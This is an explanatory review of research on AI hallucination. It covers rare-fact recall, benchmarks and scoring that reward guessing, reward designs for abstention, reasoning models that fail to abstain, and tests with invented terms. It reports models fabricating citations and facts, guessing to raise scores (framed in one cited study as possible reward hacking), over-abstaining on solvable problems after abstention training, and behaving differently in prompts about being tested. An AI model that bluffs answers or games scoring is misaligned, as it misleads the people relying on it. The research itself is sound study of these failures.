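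A model can fail on a rare fact because it never stored the fact or because it cannot recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the part of the article leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also did well on four questions about it. Two of these questions were reversed, for example asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played.

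| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts known without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain from reasoning first | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

On this evidence, recall is now the larger problem for leading models. But even the obscure facts in this test come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training data, and a birthday in one local obituary is much rarer than any of them. The results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns errors about facts that were never in the training text. They show a further source of error, since a model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored.

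### Experiments on facts seen once

All the studies above compare facts that differ in other ways besides frequency. To test the singleton theory itself, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) used simulations with different singleton rates in the training data. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases but made the models less calibrated. We would expect this trade-off if calibration and errors are linked as the theorem describes.

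Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied the same effect by training open models, including gpt-oss-20b, to propose the formula of a material with given properties. The training sets were equal in size, but the share of singletons, here combinations of chemical elements that occurred in only one example, varied from none to all. With more singletons, gpt-oss-20b proposed more formulas that were not in its training data. These included more wrong formulas but also more right ones, which the researchers count as discoveries.

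Training the model on the same examples three or five times removed the link between singletons and discoveries and made calibration worse at high singleton rates. Discoveries still rose with the singleton rate when the variety of the training set was kept fixed, so differences in variety don't explain the link.

The birthday theory treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. Because false statements far outnumber true ones, a model would then almost never discover a new truth. But in chemistry, the known materials make some new formulas much more plausible than others. If each of a model's candidates has an even chance of being right, it should make about one discovery for every hallucination. A model can therefore discover truths beyond its training text in a subject with some structure, but it will still often be wrong.

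### Errors on subjects that follow rules

An answer about options depends on arbitrary facts, such as the date of the next dividend, and on rules, such as the payoff formula. A model can apply the formula to a combination of strikes that nobody has written about, so the singleton rate has little bearing on whether it calculates the profit correctly.

Kalai and colleagues name other causes of such errors. One is that a model may be badly suited to the rule it has to learn. Early language models called trigram models predicted each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". It therefore cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", and must be wrong at least half the time however much text it learns from.

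Modern models' trouble with counting letters has a similar cause. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, found the one D by spelling the word out letter by letter in its trace, so the right steps can make up for a poor representation. Poor models may also explain invented references, since most publications are mentioned many times and should have a low singleton rate.

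Unfamiliar questions also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in training text, and that some models may get it wrong. Rare subject matter can have a similar effect, even when the rule involved is simple. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) describes a test built from logical rules, such as the rule that an organisation with a branch in a region of South America has an office in South America. GPT-4 was 21% worse at spotting false statements about less common things, such as the Tarapacá Region in Chile, than about more common ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and the size of the drop may be different today.

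In specialised fields, models face both unfamiliar cases and missing facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, reports that models can do well on standardised bar exams but often hallucinate about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. It also cites a medical study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the patient's signs. Much expert practice, including diagnostic routines and legal procedures, is hardly written down.

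Finally, models copy errors from their training text, and a false rule becomes easier to learn the more often it appears there.

### When common patterns override rare ones

A model may also have the right information and still produce a more common answer. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text containing a thousand statements that Brand A's shoes are red and one that Brand B's are blue. A model could ignore the brand and learn that shoes are red. If it gives "red" a probability of 1000/1001 every time, its average loss on these sentences is about 0.008, compared with zero for a model that has learned both facts. Learning the exception therefore reduces the loss very little.

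A perfect predictor would still predict blue for Brand B, so the loss does not favour the wrong answer. The model relies on the shortcut only if it has limited capacity or if training stops before it has learned the exception. Badhe and colleagues add that rare facts produce few updates during training, and that later updates from common text can overwrite them.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of such crowding out in small models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions with many rare subjects, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer 16% of the time. But when the researchers had it list its most likely answers, the list included the right one for 37% of the questions. Further training on correct facts raised its accuracy to 39%, and a method that also lowered the probability of its most likely wrong answers raised it to 49%. These results fit the idea that common answers were crowding out rare ones,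 but they do not show that an imbalance in the original training text was the cause.

A model can also fall back on common patterns when it has stored nothing useful. The 236 references that Smith and colleagues collected from Qwen3 8B had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. A common surname is a sensible prediction for the next word of a reference, even though it is unlikely to be the name of the paper's actual author.

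Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study cases where the prompt itself rules out the common answer. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, but the car has to be there. The researchers treat this as a contest between two associations. In their model, the odds of the shortcut answer against the right one are no lower than about the ratio of how often the two associations occur in pretraining. The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not favour either association. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since a prompt that rules out an answer ought to make it less likely. They argue that the assumption fits cases where the two cues rarely appear together in the training text.

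The researchers' experiments are more convincing than their proof. In 2,925 questions, they described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked which of the two it was. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. They also asked about the deciding facts in separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, was wrong on 24% of the main questions, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. More reasoning cut its error rate to 6%. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

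Hu and colleagues measured each scientist's fame by the length of their Wikipedia page and its numbers of views and external links. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors. The researchers suspect that narrower associations are responsible, such as those between a person and a particular award or institution. But they could not count how often these associations appear in the training data, so their claim that frequency causes the errors remains a hypothesis.

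Their last test is closest to the jade lizard, because its questions also contained everything needed for the right answer. In one of its 500 everyday scenarios, a tester is waiting to check the brakes on a trailer, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. One model recommended walking. Error rates on this test ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

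## Why does later training leave models guessing?

Pretraining leaves gaps in what a model knows, and post-training could teach it to answer "I don't know" in those cases. Kalai and colleagues point to studies in which training on human or AI feedback reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They argue that models still guess because developers choose and tune them by their scores on tests that reward guessing.

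### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. If there are finitely many possible answers and one of them is right, at least one must have a probability above zero, so abstaining is never the best policy. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher average score than abstaining when the search fails to settle the question.

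Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and SWE-bench, where a software repair either passes a set of checks or fails. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Saying "I don't know" could therefore score lower than giving a made-up answer.

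Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions alone, then added an instruction telling the model to guess if unsure, because only right answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
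| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction to guess, the older o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but was wrong more than three times as often. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. When it stopped abstaining, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right, so abstaining had been reasonable.

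### Putting a price on errors

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting L points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the second penalty as 2, which would give a threshold of about 0.67.) If a model is 60% sure of an answer, giving it gains 0.2 points on average under a penalty of 1 but loses 0.6 under a penalty of 3. Awarding t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive.

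Exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers and stated the penalty in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues want tests for language models to do the same, and call a question that states its scoring an open rubric. If the scoring is hidden, a model that answers whenever it is 60% sure will answer too rarely on some tests and too often on others. If the prompt states the penalty, the model can adjust its threshold for each test. They propose adding these instructions to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when dozens of others reward guessing.

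A made-up weight limit for a lift should carry a higher penalty than a made-up meaning for PGGB. Someone about to commit $95,000 to a jade lizard options trade should also want the model to be more confident before it answers than someone who is only curious about the name.

### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether an open rubric would make a method for reducing hallucinations look better to developers. In this method, a model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. They tested the method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of 2025. Each arrow in the table runs from the result without the check to the result with it. The error rates were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

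| Model | Right, scoring not stated | Wrong, scoring not stated | Score, open rubric, no penalty | Score, open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

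When the prompt did not state the scoring, the check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude. It also removed some right answers, which cut accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The researchers used a different method at a penalty of zero, where the prompt told the models never to abstain. Each model instead picked the better of its two answers. The small gains at zero come from having a second attempt, and do not show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

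Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, even though the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Stating the penalty for an error is of limited help if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

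The experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but not the models. It shows which methods open rubrics would favour, but not what a model would learn if developers trained it on those rubrics.

### Changing the reward in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, training encourages guessing, just as a test scored that way does. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the reward for abstaining changes.

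The training method used in the experiments compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If a model gives one wrong answer and one "I don't know", and both receive −1, training favours neither. If another attempt is right, training favours that one over both. Training therefore never favours abstaining, and in the experiments the abstention rate soon fell to almost zero. If "I don't know" receives 0 instead, training favours it over a wrong answer but still favours a right answer most.

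If a right answer is rewarded with +1 and a wrong one with −1, the average reward for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right. If abstaining has reward r, answering is therefore the better choice only when p is above (1 + r)/2. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions with retrieved documents. Before this training, it answered 48.8% of them correctly and 43.5% incorrectly.

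| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced errors by 20 points and right answers by about 4. Raising it again to +0.5 was a worse trade-off, reducing errors by under 4 points and right answers by 6. This is expected because a higher threshold makes a model withhold answers that are more likely to be right.

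Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best. But their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This sets a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which suits a confidence threshold of 50%. With a penalty of 3, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0.

The loss of correct answers can be larger. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 28.6% right and 70.6% wrong across four sets of questions when trained with a reward of −1 for abstaining. With a reward of 0, it was wrong on only 12.9% but right on only 18.6%, down from 22.7% before training. An older approach, R-Tuning, trains a model to imitate "I don't know" responses to questions it has repeatedly failed. After this training, Llama abstained on 91% of a set of school mathematics problems and solved 2%, down from 83%. The version trained with a reward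 of 0 for abstaining solved 85%, so teaching a model to abstain on obscure facts need not make it refuse problems it can solve.

Another approach trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call theirs RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average and stating 100% earns −0.4. An honest statement of confidence always does best, and its average reward is p², so the model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

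Some other measures of calibration would fail here. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, a model that honestly stated 30% confidence in its answer would score about −0.31 on average. It could raise its score to zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model's accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before either kind of training. Ordinary training raised it to 46, making the model more overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, while RLCR reduced it to 21, which is still large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide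 to System 1 Models* (2026) says that the reward supplies the right incentive but doesn't guarantee that the model will be calibrated, so developers still have to check calibration on fresh data. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

RLCR lets the reader or program that receives an answer decide when to abstain. Either can ignore answers below a chosen confidence, but will still discard some right ones.

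### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Some questions can't be answered, however much a model knows. A dog owner might write that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out the problem. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

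Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is meant to help. When the researchers let one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed level or fell. The models often made up information that was missing from the questions. Their reasoning traces contained more expressions of doubt than ordinary answers do, but the models tended to leave that doubt out of their final answers.

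Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the stage responsible by testing Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on preferences between answers improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced it. This fits the incentive account, since such tasks reward finding a solution but not noticing that there isn't one. But abstention on questions with missing details had already dropped sharply during the training on examples, so the reward is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers suspect that the examples contained too few questions of this kind.

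Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same problem in newer open models. Across six model families, the reasoning versions had a larger gap between answering and abstaining than the ordinary versions, and they abstained less reliably than people did. Yet the reasoning models typically identified the missing information in the first quarter of their traces. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't.

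Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that penalised them for reasoning further once they had worked out whether anything was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, their reasoning traces became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and they came from the same collections as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on other material. Still, the result suggests that the loss of abstention comes from how developers train models to reason and can be reversed.

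Other results are mixed or show smaller effects. Kirichenko and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that turning on reasoning mode made Qwen models only slightly less likely to abstain on medical questions. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about what a robot can see. Reasoning slightly improved abstention in the smallest model and worsened it in larger ones. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, is a clearer exception because it left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered.

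### How much do incentives explain?

There is good evidence that rewards affect guessing. When Wei and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining, the behaviour of the models they tested, which were mainly small, changed too. The evidence that public benchmarks lead developers to choose rewards that encourage guessing is weaker. Kalai and colleagues concede, in OpenAI's announcement of their work, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a lower score on one benchmark does not always stop a developer from releasing a more cautious model.

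Developers often train models against a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models and language-model graders favour confident, detailed answers whether or not they are true. If so, changing how benchmarks are scored would leave much of the incentive to guess in place.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive account on citations, with predictions registered in advance. He put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, some from before post-training and some from after it. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller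 effect. Naboulsi also trained a simple program to compare answers by the surface features of their citations, without checking that the works existed. It scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

We would expect these results if training had rewarded answers that merely look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, and that did not happen. Another, simpler explanation is that a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply references when asked, even if no reward ever favoured false ones. His verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and he notes that proving it would require changing the reward during training. Wei and colleagues did this for factual questions, but none of these studies did so for citations.

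*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining. It argues that the model only computes the next token, so incentives can change its style but not the fact that it must generate something. This is a fair warning against treating a "guess" as a deliberate decision. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely. A single instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%, which is much more than a change of style for someone relying on the answers.

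In ordinary use, people rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty but keep guessing when it doesn't, and their experiment cannot rule this out. Developers can partly make up for the missing threshold with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless abstentions. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (2025), gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, made fewer confident errors when the prompt praised caution and gave riskier answers when it praised competence.

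Incentives to abstain also do little about errors that a model makes with high confidence. A model that gave a 95% probability to the claim that the jade lizard has no upside risk would still do best to answer under a penalty of 9 for wrong answers. "I don't know" would be a poor reply anyway, because simple arithmetic can settle the question.

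## How often do current models get specialised questions wrong?

On one test of factual knowledge in autumn 2026, the published hallucination rates of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. The models differ greatly in how readily they guess, but neither figure is the share of a model's answers that were wrong.

The test, AA-Omniscience, covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out the methods of the firm that runs it, each model answers 3,000 open questions once, without web search or other tools. The firm's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

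wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined. Suppose a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 5. Its hallucination rate is 15/20, or 75%. A second model gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 60. Its rate is only 20/80, or 25%, although it gave more wrong answers than the first.

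### Leading models on AA-Omniscience

The 59% figure is for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table lists these rates alongside accuracy and adds Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test.

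| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 14–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two and leave out partly right answers. The approximate figures for Fable and Opus come from the firm's published net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Because of rounding, Fable's rate could be anywhere between 51% and 63%. Astra's accuracy was second to Fable's, so it must lie between Opus's and Fable's.

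Fable and Opus both guess on at least half of the questions they cannot answer correctly, but Fable can answer more questions correctly, so it has fewer chances to guess. Argon rarely guesses. About one in 25 of its answers is wrong, compared with about one in five of Opus's, but Argon answers only about half of the questions. The test questions are hard, so all these models should make fewer errors on everyday ones.

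Which model did best depends on the cost of an error. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and on that measure Fable leads with 67, followed by Carbon with 54, Opus with 48 and Argon with 46. If each wrong answer cost 9 points instead, the same answers would give Argon about 29 points, Carbon about 16 and Fable about −29. (The models might have answered differently if the prompt had stated that penalty.)

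A low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%. Reasoning effort also affects the rate, which for Gemini 4 Carbon was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium.

The rate also depends on the questions. In September, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% and GPT-6 Astra's at 51%. A month later, on the new version, Argon's rate was 4% and GPT-6 Astra's was 50%. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. The firm does not explain why the changes affected Argon so much more. Perhaps Argon mostly answered when it had good grounds to, so many of its supposed errors were due to faulty questions.

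### Questions about things that do not exist

AA-Omniscience needs a correct answer for every question, and these answers are hard to collect for very obscure subjects. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, avoided this problem by asking about 62,411 terms and names that do not exist. Any information a model supplies about one of them is invented, so a grader only has to decide whether the model abstained.

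They made the terms by taking apart real ones from medicine, science and law and recombining the pieces. For example, they joined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it to get "entermolecule chemistry". For the names of events, conferences, places and creative works, they combined a common pattern such as "Methods in" with a rarer phrase from the same category, to produce a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", for example. They then discarded every candidate that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

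This filter missed a few real terms. A web search on part of the set suggested that 4.6% of the terms and names existed, but removing them did not change the findings.

Six small open models answered questions about the full set, and 17 others answered questions about parts of it. Some prompts were about whether a thing existed, while others presupposed that it did and were about what it meant, when it was introduced or where it was discovered. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgements on a sample agreed well with those of four people. The hallucination rate here is the share of all replies that were not abstentions. The table shows some of the results for invented terms.

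| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the Gemini models tested, treated invented terms as real in 6% of its answers about existence and 42% of its answers about meaning. It therefore often explained terms whose existence it would have denied if asked directly. It also did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four kinds of question. (The study did not include the Gemini 4 models, whose rates on AA-Omniscience are so low.)

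The figure for meaning may somewhat overstate how often models hallucinate. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, and a model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has read it much as a doctor would. The test can still count that reply as a hallucination. Questions about dates leave less room for a sensible reading, because a term's parts don't show when it originated. Gemini 3.6 Flash still gave a date or something like one for 14% of the terms.

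The test can also be too lenient, because a reply that denies that one thing exists may invent another. When asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information in 17% of them.

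### From invented terms to rare ones

People seldom ask about things that do not exist, so the test matters mainly if it predicts how models handle real but obscure subjects. To check this, Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same questions about real terms and names that appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and about common ones that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject set, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts and 0.31 with those for common ones.

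A model that readily explains invented terms is therefore likely to answer readily about rare ones too. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the answers about rare concepts were wrong, because it covers only whether the models abstained, and a model may know a term that appears only ten times. A high abstention rate can also be a fault. The models that abstained most often on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, also tended to abstain more on common ones.

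Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial assistants to abstain, probably because the search found nothing. They expect it to help less with rare terms, since a search may return a few pages while the model still has a poor grasp of the subject. Searches in languages other than English may also find too little about things that do exist, which would lead models to abstain needlessly. Privacy or security concerns prevent some organisations from letting a model search the web at all, for example in health care, where mistakes can cause serious harm.

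### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Someone with a specialised question might choose a larger model, one that reasons before answering, or one trained for the field. PhantomBench gives mixed results for all three choices.

In the Qwen 3 family, models generally abstained more reliably as they grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model did worse. When asked where invented events and other invented things were located, the 14-billion model answered 16% of the time and the 32-billion model 43%. When asked what invented terms meant, Llama's 8-billion model answered 26% of the time and its 70-billion model 51%, though these came from different releases (3.1 and 3.3), so size was not the only difference. Larger models recall more rare facts, as the tests of scholarly references found, but they do not necessarily get better at recognising which facts they lack.

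The reasoning models were good at denying that invented things existed but poor on the other questions. DeepSeek-R1 32B, for example, treated 9% of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 67% of them when asked what they meant. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned at the medium level instead of the low one, the share of invented terms it explained fell from 55% to 41%. These results exclude some of its longer traces, which ran out of space before reaching an answer. Reasoning models may therefore guess more because of how developers trained them rather than because they reason for longer, which would fit the abstention experiments in the previous section.

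Jung and Gonen compared three specialist models with their general counterparts on invented terms from the relevant field, averaging over the four kinds of question. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, answered instead of abstaining 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model. Two specialist versions of Mistral 7B did worse than the original. BioMistral answered 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the original, and SaulLM, a legal model, answered 90% of the time, compared with 64%. All of these models are small and fairly old, so the figures are weak evidence about the specialist products that hospitals or law firms might buy today. They show that training on a field's texts can make a model more likely to explain invented terms.

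### Invented microbes

A test in microbiology produced an even wider range of results. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave 57 models the names of 200 species that do not exist. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and some were made-up Latin, such as "Solispira lumina". The rest combined a real genus or species name with an invented one. For example, "Mycobacterium ferrum" has a real genus, and "Temporibacter coli" shares its species name with *E. coli*.

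The models had to rate how much they knew about each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or respond "NA" if the name was not real or they had no information. Any rating other than "NA" counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5, 92% for Llama 3.2 3B and 34% over all the models. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the high rates mostly describe older and smaller systems.

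A rating is less harmful than a made-up description, and a model that claims "limited" knowledge of Solispira lumina is only slightly wrong. But many models failed even though the prompt made abstaining unusually easy. Allowing the answer "NA" did little for Llama 3 8B, which accepted 98% of the invented names under a short prompt that did not mention this option and 97.5% under a longer one that did. Its rate fell to 74% only when the prompt also defined each level of knowledge, for instance by the number of scientific articles.

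Münch and colleagues also asked models about the traits of real microbes and scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy over the possible answers so that it cannot score well by always giving the most common one. The average was 90% for whether a species forms spores but only 53% for whether it forms biofilms (layers of microbes stuck to a surface), where random guessing would get 50%. So even within one narrow field, a model's accuracy on one kind of question is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

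### Specialist questions with known answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, directly compared specialist and general questions. They registered their predictions before scoring any answers, then put 142 factual questions to five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. Each question had a complete version and one without its main subject, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

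Excluding abstentions, 57.4% of the models' answers to specialist questions were wrong across both versions, compared with 34.0% for general questions. The gap was between 21 and 25 percentage points for every model. On the complete versions alone, about 51% of specialist answers and 29% of general ones were wrong.

But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of obscurity on accuracy, because 34 of the 64 specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model that gets one of those wrong may be repeating a common error, like the one about body heat, rather than making up an answer because it lacks the knowledge.

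Nearly all the other specialist questions came from a multiple-choice exam in clinical knowledge, and the models got 58% of the complete versions wrong. A fault in the questions affects this figure. In 14 of the 142 questions, all from multiple-choice exams, the wording referred to answer options that the models could not see, and most of the answers to these were wrong. Some of the 14 were geography questions in the general group, so the fault affected both groups. Without the 14 questions, the gap between specialist and general questions was slightly larger, at 26 percentage points. The choice of TruthfulQA is harder to correct for. A better test would match rare and common questions of the same form, such as the birthdays of obscure and famous people.

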